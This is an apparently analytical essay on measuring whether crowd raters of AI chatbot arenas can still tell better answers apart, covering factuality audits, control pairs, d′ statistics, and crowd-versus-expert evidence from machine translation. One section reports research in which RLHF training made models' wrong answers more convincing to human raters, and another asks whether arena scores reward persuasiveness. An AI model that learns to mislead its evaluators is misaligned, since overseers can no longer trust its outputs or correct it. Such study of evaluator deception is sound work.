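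The AUC can also rise when raters haven't changed at all, for instance if one developer's models start writing much longer answers. For tracking, it is better to follow the coefficients γ on a fixed set of model pairs, with the same definition of one unit every month. Best of all would be to add an independent measure of quality, q, such as the difference in the share of true claims between the two answers:

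log-odds of a vote for A = a − b + γz + λq.

If γ holds steady while λ falls towards zero, raters are still responding to style but no longer to substance. This pattern is much closer to what we want to detect than γ alone. Errors in measuring q also bias λ towards zero, so the trend in λ is more trustworthy than its level.

### Arena's factuality audit

In July 2026 Arena began to measure the factuality of answers, which could serve as q. It takes a random sample of contests and extracts the claims from each answer, keeping only objective ones that a web search could verify. AI agents search for evidence and give each claim a probability of being true. Arena then adjusts those probabilities using a set of claims with carefully verified labels. The answer with the higher average probability wins the "factuality battle", and a larger difference counts as a stronger win.

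An answer with no checkable claims ties with an answer whose claims are mostly true, and beats one whose claims are false. If neither answer makes a checkable claim, the contest counts only towards human preference.

To combine the two kinds of result, Arena fits one set of scores to both. Leaving out a small technical penalty, the fit minimises

(1 − w) × (error on human votes) + w × (error on factuality results),

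where the weight w is 25% by default. Suppose that A wins 60% of human votes against B but only 40% on factuality. With just these two models, the combined share is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, which cuts A's lead from 70 points to 35. A would lose its lead altogether only if its factuality share fell below 20%. The combined ranking is optional, and users have to switch it on.

Arena has labelled over 2 million claims, 1.3 million of them from about 130,000 text contests and the rest from contests where models could search the web. About 87% of the claims in text contests and 89% in search contests were true. Text answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵). Errors probably cluster in some answers, so the real share should be lower.

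Across models, preference and factuality have only a weak positive correlation. As the weight on factuality grows, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rise or hold steady, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models fall or hold steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 drop sharply, and most open models also fall. Preference scores have been climbing for nearly all developers, but only OpenAI's flagship models have steadily become more factual.

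The audit also helps explain the ranking of Claude Opus 4.8, which the crowd placed about 20 points below the older Opus 4.6. According to Arena, Opus 4.8 was the most factual Opus model so far, so raters preferred a less factual one. They may have had good reason to, since a model can become more factual by giving people less information.

The weak correlation doesn't show that raters can't see errors. A model that refuses to answer makes no false claims but deserves to lose votes. Models also differ fairly little in factuality, which keeps the correlation low. Estimating λ from individual votes would be more informative, and Arena can do this because it has human votes and fact checks on the same contests.

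The checkers are AI systems too, and they have their own biases. Adjusting the probabilities makes those probabilities right on average, but the checkers could still be too harsh on one developer's phrasing. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checks "very pedantic" and gives this as one reason for not using a higher weight. The checks also miss anything a web search can't settle, such as whether advice suits the person who asked for it.

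### Are the votes shallow?

Arena thinks it is acceptable to reward style, since clear communication is part of a good answer. But it worries that a stylish answer can hide errors, and it prefers to look for those errors directly. It also says that people increasingly ask models about subjects they don't know, and that models are becoming better than people at checking facts. Arena thus comes close to conceding that crowd raters are reaching the limit of what they can judge, at least on facts.

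Surge AI, a critic of Arena, says the site's voters skim for two seconds and pick whatever looks impressive. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI sells evaluation by experts, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The 52% is also hard to interpret without knowing whether ties count as votes. If every vote picked a winner, random voting would produce about 50% disagreement. If ties count, random voting would produce more disagreement than that, so 52% could still reflect some real agreement.

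In one of Surge AI's examples, the winning answer claimed that a round 9-inch cake tin is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Anyone with a ruler could check that, so the voter was probably careless. Carelessness calls for a different remedy than a limit on the rater's ability, because a careless rater might do well with more time or a small payment.

Goedecke argues that people who compare answers for the sake of comparing them may be swayed by padding, but people who need working code soon notice which model produces it. Data from Zilinskas and colleagues partly fit this. Using more bold text than the rival model was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when users voted after a single question, but only 7% higher odds when they voted after a longer conversation. However, users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

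Real conversations also give raters fewer chances to spot errors than the critics imply. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found that most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 answers made factual claims, and nine of those contained an error. Two users picked the option with the most mistakes, while an expert on Italian comics tested a model until it made something up. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* ran a more direct test with deliberately flawed answers and found a worrying tolerance of factual errors.

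Some people suspect that arena scores increasingly track persuasiveness. They argue that as questions get harder to check, the most convincing answer is less often the best one, and raters vote for the convincing one. The evidence so far is weak. Several models from 2025 scored higher than an earlier trend predicted, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1455 against an expected 1384, and some of them also did badly on tests of whether a model reinforces users' delusions. But the trend was based on few data points, Arena changed its default scoring in May 2025, and new reasoning models may simply have been better than the trend predicted.

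Arena's finding that preference has risen faster than factuality at most companies fits the conjecture a little better, although answers can improve in many ways unrelated to factuality. A sharper test would use contests where one answer is clearly more factual and the two are similar in length and layout. If the less factual answer wins more often among newer models than among older ones on equally difficult prompts, persuasion becomes a serious explanation.

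## Testing raters on pairs whose better answer is known

The analyst sets the difference between the two answers in a control pair in advance, so it can be separated from noise in the raters' judgments. If raters become less accurate on the same pairs from one year to the next, the raters or their working conditions must have changed, because the answers are the same.

### Building the pairs

The control pairs that are easiest to build set a right answer against a wrong one on a question that anyone can check. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built 310 from hard programming problems, pairing a reference solution with a GPT-4 program that failed, and another 116 from maths problems that GPT-4o had got wrong. Even an official answer key needs checking, because two of those 116 reference answers turned out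 to be wrong.

The right and wrong answers in these pairs came from different authors, so they also differed in style. When AI models judged the programming pairs, they chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, possibly because they favoured GPT-4's way of writing code. It is safer to sample one model repeatedly until it has given both a right and a wrong answer.

Inserting an error into a good answer gives finer control. Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 factual questions, then changed one to three facts, such as names, dates or numbers, in one answer without changing its style. Using two separately written answers is more realistic than pairing an answer with an edited copy of itself, because much of a rater's work in a real comparison is finding the suspicious claim. When the two texts differ in only one place, the rater notices it immediately.

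The unedited answer also needs to be checked for errors, or raters who correctly notice one will be marked wrong. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), AI judges appeared to raise false alarms about answers that had avoided a planted error. Human reviewers looked at 25 of these cases and found no false alarms, and in 22 of them the judge had caught some other real error.

An analyst can make a placebo pair without editing either answer, by giving one model the same prompt twice with the same settings. If the analyst labels the two answers A and B at random, neither label should win more often in the long run. Placebo pairs therefore test the whole voting procedure, including its confidence intervals. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes such a test on Arena, in which researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with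 four other models between them. The gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, so Arena's confidence intervals had described the uncertainty correctly, although the paper treats the gap as an unfair advantage for developers who test several variants.

The analyst can detect drift in the raters by having people rate the same control pairs every few months. Each round needs new raters from the same source, because people do better on material they have seen before. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), people who reviewed the errors they had marked in translations found others they had missed. The control pairs should stay private so that raters can't look up the answers.

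### From accuracy to d′

Accuracy on control pairs converts into d′, the standard measure of discrimination:

d′ = √2 · z(p),

where p is the share of correct choices and z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. For 76% correct, z is 0.71 and d′ is about 1.0. For 55% correct, z is 0.126 and d′ is about 0.18. Guessing gives a d′ of zero.

In Thurstone's model, d′ is Δ/σ, the real difference between two answers divided by the noise in how raters perceive one answer. Δ can't change on a frozen pair, so any change in d′ must come from σ. If accuracy falls from 76% to 64%, d′ falls from 1.0 to 0.5, so the noise must have doubled. Detecting a fall of that size with 90% power takes about 300 votes in each round, while detecting a fall from 76% to 70% takes about 1,140.

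Raters could do as well as ever on frozen pairs of answers from 2024 and still be unable to tell which of two answers from 2026 is better, because some of the noise comes from the answers. To detect this, the analyst has to build new control pairs from current models' answers, with the same kinds of error as the frozen pairs.

Position bias makes raters look slightly less able than they are. To correct for it, let H be how often raters pick the first answer when it is better and F how often they pick it when it is worse. Then

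d′ = (z(H) − z(F)) / √2.

If H is 85% and F is 40%, overall accuracy is 72.5%, which would give a d′ of 0.85. Correcting for response bias raises it to 0.91. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) also separates discrimination from response bias in this kind of choice, for a task where people picked out the answer written by an AI or by a human.

The first formula also works for raters who score one answer at a time. *Represented but misread* (2026) replaces p with the AUC, since both measure how often the right item in a pair is ranked higher.

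### Accuracy and the size of the difference

A single accuracy figure applies only to one size of difference. The psychometric function shows how accuracy rises as the difference, x, gets larger. One common version is

p(x) = ½ + (½ − λ)(1 − e^(−(x/α)^β)).

The curve starts at 50%, where raters guess, and levels off at 1 − λ. The lapse rate λ is how often raters err even when the difference is obvious, for example because they skimmed or pressed the wrong button. A larger α means raters need a larger difference to reach a given accuracy, and β controls the slope.

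The threshold is usually the difference at which raters are right 75% of the time. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) calculates it this way for people judging which of two charts shows the stronger correlation. People could detect smaller differences when the correlations were high. Thresholds for AI answers may also depend on how good the answers are, which is another reason not to rely on old pairs alone.

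The threshold and the lapse rate help to separate inability from carelessness. Raters who can no longer judge subtle errors have a higher threshold but still catch absurd ones. Careless or tired raters also miss absurd errors, which raises their lapse rate. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that people's accuracy at judging news articles fell after about 30 judgments in a row. But its 1,054 participants made only 2,318 judgments in total, so very few can have made more than 30. It still makes sense to spread control pairs evenly over a session.

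### A worked example

In an invented example, a company prepares answers that each make ten factual claims, along with rival answers in which one, two, four or eight of the ten claims are false. Crowd raters cast 400 votes at each error level.

| False claims out of ten | Correct votes | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 58% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 276 | 69% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 344 | 86% | 1.53 |
| 8 | 380 | 95% | 2.33 |

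The curve fits these figures with α = 3.0, β = 1.5 and λ = 0.045. The threshold is the value of x at which p is 0.75. The last bracket in the formula must then equal 0.25/0.455, or 0.55, which makes (x/3)^1.5 equal to 0.80. This gives an x of about 2.6, so these raters need between two and three false claims to be right three times out of four.

The 75% threshold is only a convention, so it doesn't mark the rater limit. When one answer has one more false claim than the other, raters are well below the threshold but still pick the better answer 58% of the time, which an arena with thousands of votes would easily detect. But two frontier models rarely differ by a false claim in every answer. If model B makes one more false claim than model A in one contest out of five, and the models are otherwise equal, A wins 50% + 0.2 × 8%, or 51.6%, of contests. Detecting that advantage takes about 10,300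 decisive votes, even though raters do better than chance in the contests where the answers differ.

Suppose the company repeats the test a year later. If the threshold has doubled, accuracy at the four error sizes falls to 53%, 58%, 69% and 86%. If the lapse rate has risen by ten percentage points instead, accuracy falls to 56%, 65%, 78% and 85%. The results for the largest errors are almost identical, so a company that tested only those couldn't tell whether its raters had become less able or more careless.

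#### How many control pairs

The number of pairs needed depends on the smallest error that matters. Distinguishing 58% accuracy from guessing takes about 411 votes, by the same formula as for an ordinary comparison, or 411 pairs if each pair gets one vote. Collecting five votes per pair reduces the number of pairs needed, but some pairs are easier than others, so votes on the same pair are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, the company would need 740 votes on 148 pairs.

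Showing that raters have reached their limit requires an equivalence test, which takes more votes. If the raters are guessing, it takes about 1,080 independent votes to show that their accuracy is within five percentage points of 50%.

These numbers apply to a group of raters. With twenty control pairs per person, each person's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to catch someone who clicks at random on easy pairs, but not to rank people on difficult ones. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) derives a lower limit on the errors of any such test, and the limit rises as good and poor raters become more alike.

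### Tests from sensory science

Food scientists often need to know whether people notice a change in a recipe, regardless of which version they prefer. In a triangle test, a taster gets three samples, two of them identical, and picks the odd one out. In an ABX test, the taster tries samples A and B, then a third sample, X, and says whether X matches A or B. A taster who guesses will be right about 33% of the time in the triangle test and 50% in the ABX test.

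Discrimination tests can separate raters who see no difference between AI answers from raters who see one but don't care about it or disagree about which answer is better. Anyone can match identical texts, so the answers in a test all have to be different. In a triangle test, for example, raters could read two different answers from model A and one from model B, all to the same prompt, and pick the one that came from a different model than the other two.

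Accuracy in these tests isn't comparable with accuracy in a forced choice. With a d′ of 1.0, a person is right 76% of the time in a forced choice between two options, roughly 60% of the time in ABX, and only 42% of the time in a triangle test. The triangle test therefore needs nearly ten times as many trials as the forced choice to show that people aren't guessing. Listeners in Jepsen and Jensen's speech test found the odd clip 70% of the time, which corresponds to a large difference, with a d′ of about 2.5.

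Passing a triangle test doesn't show that raters can judge quality, because they can pass by recognising a model's style. The test is most useful alongside control pairs. If raters pick out the odd answer easily but miss factual errors in the control pairs, they can tell the models apart but can't reliably judge which answer is more accurate.

### What people score when the truth is known

#### Wen and colleagues, and a failed replication

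In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They trained two small models to score well on stand-ins for human approval. One model answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs.

For the questions, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, read the model's argument for one of two answers and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run the code. The raters judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. A false acceptance is a wrong output that a rater called correct.

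| Task | False acceptances | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model built from Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Greater generosity from raters can't by itself explain the rise in false acceptances on the questions. About half of the answers were right both before and after training, so generosity alone would have left the total number of mistakes roughly unchanged. Instead, the total rose, and in the first row the raters ended up doing worse than guessing. They didn't put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after training.

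The explanation is much less certain than the measurements. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have known the right answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model saw none of the passage. Without the information it needed to answer correctly, the model could earn rewards only by giving answers that sounded right. When they restored the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed near 50%.

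Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human raters. The original experiment therefore still shows that the same raters can become much worse at catching errors when wrong answers get more persuasive. It is weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback makes models more persuasive when they are wrong.

#### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

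Crowd raters do badly on specialist questions even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Without help, people were right 55% of the time, a d′ of about 0.18. After questioning a GPT-3.5 model, they reached 71%, still below the model's own 75%. In a second study, people researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong, so raters' confidence is a poor guide to whether they can still judge answers correctly.

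*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports similar accuracy for people before any discussion or advice, between 41% and 52% across its experiments.

People do better on ordinary factual answers. On the 100 pairs that Findeis and colleagues built by inserting errors, three non-expert raters called a tie 18% of the time and picked the more accurate answer in 77% of their other votes, for a d′ of about 1.0. Counting each tie as half right gives an accuracy of 72% and a d′ of 0.8. But each pair had up to three false facts in five or eight sentences, and answers from two frontier models probably differ by less than that.

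Wu and Aji's 2023 experiment comes closest to a psychometric curve for crowd raters. GPT-4 wrote answers of about 100 words to 40 everyday questions, varying the number and kind of errors. The reported Elo scores imply that the correct answer would win 52% of the time against one with a single minor error, 58% against one with about three minor errors and 59% against one with about three major errors, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day to someone under stress. Ties count as half a win, which pulls these shares towards 50%. Even so, scores from 20 graduates who rated a smaller sample imply 83% for the major errors, so careful readers could see them. The crowd's result looks more like inattention than a limit on ability.

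*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, shows how misleading accuracy can be when people judge one answer at a time. In it, 24 professionals checked 15 GPT-5 answers to reasoning questions. Seven of the answers had a planted error. For judgments of single answers, d′ is z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted).

| Length of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
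|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 76% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 81% | 46% | 1.0 |
| Long | 80% | 69% | 0.3 |

People accepted 72% of the right short answers but an even larger share of the wrong ones, so the 72% isn't evidence of skill. Making raters choose between two answers avoids this problem, because they can't accept both. The effect of length is uncertain, since each length had only two or three wrong answers, and those may have differed in other ways. Friedman and colleagues had changed only the conclusions, so the wrong conclusions contradicted the reasoning above them. These errors should have been easy to find, yet people missed many of them.

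Nobody seems to have published a full psychometric curve for crowd raters on answers from the frontier models of late 2026. These experiments show that people can be close to guessing on specialist questions, but they don't measure how large an error must be for today's voters to notice it.

### When control pairs mislead

Planted errors are often easier to spot than natural ones, because developers have already trained and tested their models to remove the errors that people notice. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote for them. Changing a date at random is unlikely to produce an error that is as hard to find. Poor results on planted errors are therefore strong evidence that raters have reached a limit, but good results are only weak evidence that they haven't.

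How researchers select the errors also matters. *FLAWS* (2025) used AI models to insert errors into scientific papers and then filtered out unsuitable ones. The filters removed some types of error more than others, which changed the mix. A rater's accuracy on such a set applies only to the errors that remained.

A good alternative is to find an answer in which a model made an error on its own, have an expert correct it, and pair the original with the corrected version. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) offers some suitable errors, since experts checked the errors in its datasets and the medical set contains only errors that models made naturally. But current models match or beat the paper's conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets, so analysts will need harder examples for frontier models.

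Raters may also recognise the test. If control pairs look different from the rest, people will concentrate on them and relax afterwards. Control pairs should therefore come from the same kinds of prompt as ordinary pairs, have the same layout and make up only a small share of each session. Comparing how long raters spend on control pairs and on ordinary ones gives a rough check of whether they have noticed the difference.

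Discarding everyone who fails the control pairs may improve a dataset, but the accuracy of those who remain is weak evidence of how accurate raters are in an arena that counts everyone's votes. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) asked crowd workers to mark errors in summaries, and only 24% passed the attention checks, even though passing earned a bonus.

Some raters may be asking a chatbot to judge for them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two reviewers suspected that an AI model had written 17.9% of the responses to an online survey. Checkable questions are especially easy to hand to a chatbot, and the control pair then measures how well the chatbot can tell the answers apart. To detect this, an analyst could include some errors that popular chatbots are known to miss. Raters who miss exactly those errors but catch almost all the others are probably using a chatbot.

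Many people also ask models for recommendations or opinions, and raters' accuracy on factual questions doesn't carry over to those prompts. For these, the analyst can plant a different kind of flaw, such as a dinner suggestion that ignores the user's nut allergy. The analyst should keep results for each kind of prompt separate, because the limits of raters' judgment in medicine can't be used to infer their limits on travel advice.

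Arenas can't prepare control pairs in advance because users write their own prompts. An arena could insert an error into one of the answers, but the user might act on the false information. Placebo pairs don't carry this risk, so an arena could mix them into its normal traffic. It could also invite users to judge a stored control pair after they vote on their own, although those who accept are likely to be more careful than those who don't.

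## Comparing crowd verdicts with expert verdicts

Control pairs only show whether raters notice planted errors. An analyst can check whether a crowd misses real differences between two models' ordinary answers by asking experts to judge the same answers. Experts make mistakes too, but if they consistently prefer one model while the crowd's vote is even, the crowd has probably missed a real difference.

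### Setting up the comparison

Experts and crowd raters should judge the same pairs of responses under the same conditions. Neither group should see the models' names, and both should have the same instructions, time limit and access to a search engine. If experts have ten minutes per pair and the crowd has two, any difference between their verdicts may be due only to the difference in time.

Expert raters need expertise in the subject of the prompt, so a cardiologist judging answers about tax law counts as a non-expert. Some fields also train judgement better than others. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research showing that expert intuition is reliable only where there are regularities to learn and people get enough practice with feedback. Medical diagnosis may meet those conditions, but long-range political forecasting doesn't.

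At least two experts and two crowd raters should judge each pair, because agreement within each group limits how much the groups can agree with each other. If two experts agree 65% of the time, nobody should expect the crowd to match them 90% of the time. Detailed written standards can make expert verdicts a better benchmark. Goldfarb and colleagues' experts used such standards to judge the neutrality of AI answers about the news, and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72.

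The result also depends on whether the analyst compares individuals or majorities. Fifteen crowd raters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 79% of the time if their errors are independent. A large crowd can therefore match a single expert even if each member is much less able. But a majority vote doesn't remove errors caused by a bias that the whole crowd shares, such as a preference for longer answers.

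### Correcting for unreliable raters

Suppose two experts agree on 70% of pairs, two crowd raters agree on 60%, and an expert and a crowd rater also agree on 60%. The last figure understates the crowd's accuracy, because some of the disagreements are the experts' mistakes.

If one answer in each pair is better and raters make independent errors, the formula for three raters' agreement also works for two groups. As before, d is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of picking the better answer. Write A_EE for the agreement between two experts, A_CC for two crowd raters and A_EC for one of each. The crowd's d is then

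d_C = (2A_EC − 1) / √(2A_EE − 1) = 0.2 / √0.4 = 0.32,

so a crowd rater picks the better answer about 66% of the time. By the same reasoning, an expert picks it 82% of the time. Both figures assume that raters in a group are equally accurate on every pair.

An analyst may also want to know whether the two groups look for the same qualities. For this, the psychologist Charles Spearman's correction for attenuation removes the noise of both groups:

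r = (2A_EC − 1) / √((2A_EE − 1)(2A_CC − 1)) = 0.2 / √(0.4 × 0.2) = 0.71.

An r of 1 means that the crowd and the experts lean the same way on the same pairs once we allow for noise. Here r is lower, which suggests that the crowd also responds to something the experts ignore. If crowd raters shared only the experts' standard and applied it correctly 66% of the time, they would agree with each other on 55% of pairs. They agree on 60%, so something else, perhaps length or tone, must be moving their votes in the same direction.

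The two corrections can make the same crowd look very different. In each of these invented cases, two experts agree 70% of the time.

| Invented case | Crowd–crowd agreement | Crowd–expert agreement | Crowd accuracy, by the experts' standard | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same standard, much noisier crowd | 52% | 56% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Partly shared standard | 60% | 60% | 66% | 0.71 |
| Unrelated standards | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
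| Opposed standards | 60% | 40% | 34% | −0.71 |

The crowd in the first row has a perfect r but is close to guessing. Correcting for both groups' unreliability removes the noise that a test for the rater limit has to measure, so an analyst testing for that limit should correct only for the experts'. The full correction helps distinguish noise from a difference in standards.

Like the formula for three raters, this formula is unstable when the crowd is near its limit and can then give an impossible r above 1. An analyst should resample whole pairs, with all their votes, to get an interval for r, and shouldn't rely on r if the interval is very wide.

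### Reading the result

If experts favour one model and the crowd's vote is level, the crowd has probably reached its limit on those prompts. But the analyst has to compare the groups directly. If experts give model A 58% of 400 votes and the crowd gives it 54% of 400, only the experts' result is statistically significant. The four-point difference between the groups has a standard error of 3.5 points and could easily be chance, so these results don't show that experts see a difference the crowd misses. Detecting a real difference of five points between two groups takes about 2,100 independent votes from each.

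If neither the crowd nor the experts can tell the models apart, the models may be equally good, or the experts may also be unable to detect the difference. If the crowd has a clear favourite and the experts don't, the crowd may be responding to style.

Cases where experts and non-experts prefer opposite answers are the hardest to interpret. Lawyers might prefer an answer that lists every exception to a rule, while other readers prefer one that gives the rule plainly. This would be a failure of ability only if those readers don't realise that the exceptions matter. They may understand this and still want a short answer.

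When crowd raters and experts prefer different answers, an analyst can investigate why by showing the crowd raters the experts' comments on both answers, without revealing the experts' choice, and asking them to vote again. If many switch to the experts' choice, they had probably missed something. If they understand the comments and keep their votes, the two groups probably value different things. Some people change their votes even without new information, so a second group of crowd raters should vote again without seeing any comments, for comparison.

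Experts can disagree about values too, which Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism". They refer such cases to a larger group of experts and, if that group can't agree, take a majority vote. That is practical for producing a single label, but a study comparing crowds with experts should also record how the experts split, because a crowd that disagrees with 55% of them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

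### What happened in machine translation

Researchers who compare translation programs faced the same problem some years ago, when the programs became so good that crowd raters missed their errors. Much of the evidence comes from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a yearly comparison of systems.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes two earlier studies that made crowds seem adequate, because crowd ratings were close to those of "experts". Most of these experts developed translation systems, and few were professional translators. The translations also came from older, weaker systems, one set from 2012, and their errors were easier to see.

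#### The claim of human parity

Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They had bilingual crowd workers read a Chinese sentence with one translation and score the translation's accuracy from 0 to 100. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for human and machine translations, although only an equivalence test could have shown that the scores were equivalent.

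In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the same translations with two professional translators and three bilingual researchers without translation qualifications. Both groups ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations and could see the neighbouring sentences. This design is close to ideal because the groups judged the same material in the same way.

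The professionals rated the human translation significantly higher than Microsoft's, with scores of 2.25 and 1.20 on a scale similar to Elo. The researchers' scores, 1.32 and 0.94, did not differ significantly. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13.

The researchers could apparently recognise a poor translation much better than they could distinguish two good ones. The gap between the human translation and Google's, which was clearly the weakest, was 1.6 times as large for the professionals as for the researchers, while the gap between the human translation and Microsoft's was 2.7 times as large. Random noise alone doesn't explain this, because uniformly noisier ratings from the researchers should have shrunk both gaps by about the same factor. But with only two professionals and three researchers, individual differences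 could explain a lot. All three researchers were also native Chinese speakers, while one of the professionals was a native English speaker.

The choice of texts also favoured the machine. Half of the "Chinese" sentences in the test had been translated from English for an earlier competition. Translated text tends to be simpler, so it is easier to translate back. On those sentences, Toral and colleagues found no significant difference between the human translation and Microsoft's.

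#### Experts who also missed the difference

Expertise alone was not enough. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare human translations with Microsoft's machine translations, both as isolated sentences and as whole news articles. Four translators judged accuracy against the Chinese original, while four others saw only the English and judged how well it read.

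| Question | Share of decisive votes for the human translation, single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more accurate? | 46% of 189 | 58% of 178 |
| Which is better English? | 62% of 172 | 69% of 143 |

When professionals judged single sentences, they could not identify the human translation as more accurate, and if anything leaned slightly towards the machine, giving the human translation 46% of their votes. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the human translation, giving it 58%. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors assuming the votes are independent, which is optimistic with so few raters.

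The articles contained errors that readers could not detect from any single sentence. In a story about an app, the human translator always called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine used three different names that might each look acceptable alone, including one that referred to Twitter instead of WeChat.

Whether raters can tell two models apart depends on what they see as well as on who they are. In an arena that shows experts a single reply from a long coding session, votes could split evenly even if one model's program later fails. Nobody would have spotted this problem from the agreement statistics, since kappa in Läubli and colleagues' study was between 0.13 and 0.32, no better than in many crowd studies.

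#### When the rankings diverged

The largest comparison came three years later. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators score translations from WMT's 2020 competition on the same scale from 0 to 6. Both groups could see the whole document. These are some of the results for Chinese to English.

| Translation | Crowd score | Crowd rank | Professional score | Professional rank |
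|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 | 2 | 4.34 | 1 |
| Human B | 5.03 | 7 | 4.29 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 | 5 | 4.03 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 5.11 | 1 | 3.98 | 7 |
| Online-B | 4.83 | 10 | 3.89 | 10 |

The professionals ranked the two human translations highest, clearly ahead of every machine. The crowd ranked the THUNLP system first and one of the human translations seventh. Over all ten translations, the two rankings correlate at only about 0.34, and even that depends on both groups ranking the same two systems last. The crowd also scored every translation higher than the professionals did, and its scores for eight of the ten fell within a range of 0.12 points.

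For English to German, the crowd did far better. It put the same two human translations first and the same three systems last as the professionals did, and its ranking has a correlation of 0.94 with theirs. The German translations probably differed more in quality, since the professionals' scores spanned 1.84 points, compared with 0.45 for Chinese to English. This fits a crowd that notices large differences and misses small ones. However, the two crowds were different people, and the languages differ in difficulty.

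In German, the crowd misranked a third human translation. Linguists had produced it by rewording existing translations as much as possible, so it was far from literal. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine, while the crowd ranked it fifth, below two machines. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. If so, the crowd was using closeness to the original wording as a substitute for accuracy.

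Freitag and colleagues also had a second group of six professionals mark every error as major or minor. A major error usually carried a five-point penalty and a minor one a one-point penalty. No translator belonged to both groups, yet the two groups ranked the systems almost identically. The experts were therefore consistent when comparing systems, but much less so when scoring individual passages, where the correlation between the two methods was only about 0.5.

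WMT's official results agreed even less with the error-based ranking, and for Chinese to English the correlation was negative. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using crowd raters, because WMT's crowd compared each translation with a human translation and never saw the Chinese. For English to German, WMT used a mix of researchers and translators and the correlation was still low, so the procedure probably also contributed to the disagreement.

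#### How the yearly evaluation changed

WMT has since changed both its raters and its procedure. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which raters marked errors in whole documents, or long extracts from them, before giving a score. Two people usually rated each passage. For most languages, every rater also completed the same "control task", which let the organisers estimate how strict and reliable each rater was.

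The organisers also made the comparison more informative. For news, speech and social media, they chose source texts that a program predicted would be hard to translate. For most languages, they then had people judge only the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most. An arena could select its prompts the same way, but the measured gap between models would no longer represent ordinary use.

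The new raters included professional translators but also, depending on the language, university students, bilingual employees of an AI company and high-performing workers from a crowdsourcing platform. Even among professionals, skill seems to matter. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled translators found 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had marked, while WMT's raters had found only 21% of the errors that the skilled translators marked.

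WMT26 (2026) planned "contrastive" evaluation and promised that people would rate nearly all the systems, so that automatic scores would no longer decide which ones reached human raters. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) offers some evidence for comparing translations directly, citing a study where raters who marked errors in two translations side by side agreed more often and were better at recognising translations of equal quality. The evaluation involved 383 raters and 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

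Machine translation has since caught up with human translation on many of these tests. In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 15 language pairs, while the human translation was in the top group for only six. The 2018 claim was premature, but crowd and expert verdicts may agree again once the difference they disagreed about is gone.

### Arena's crowd and its expert prompts

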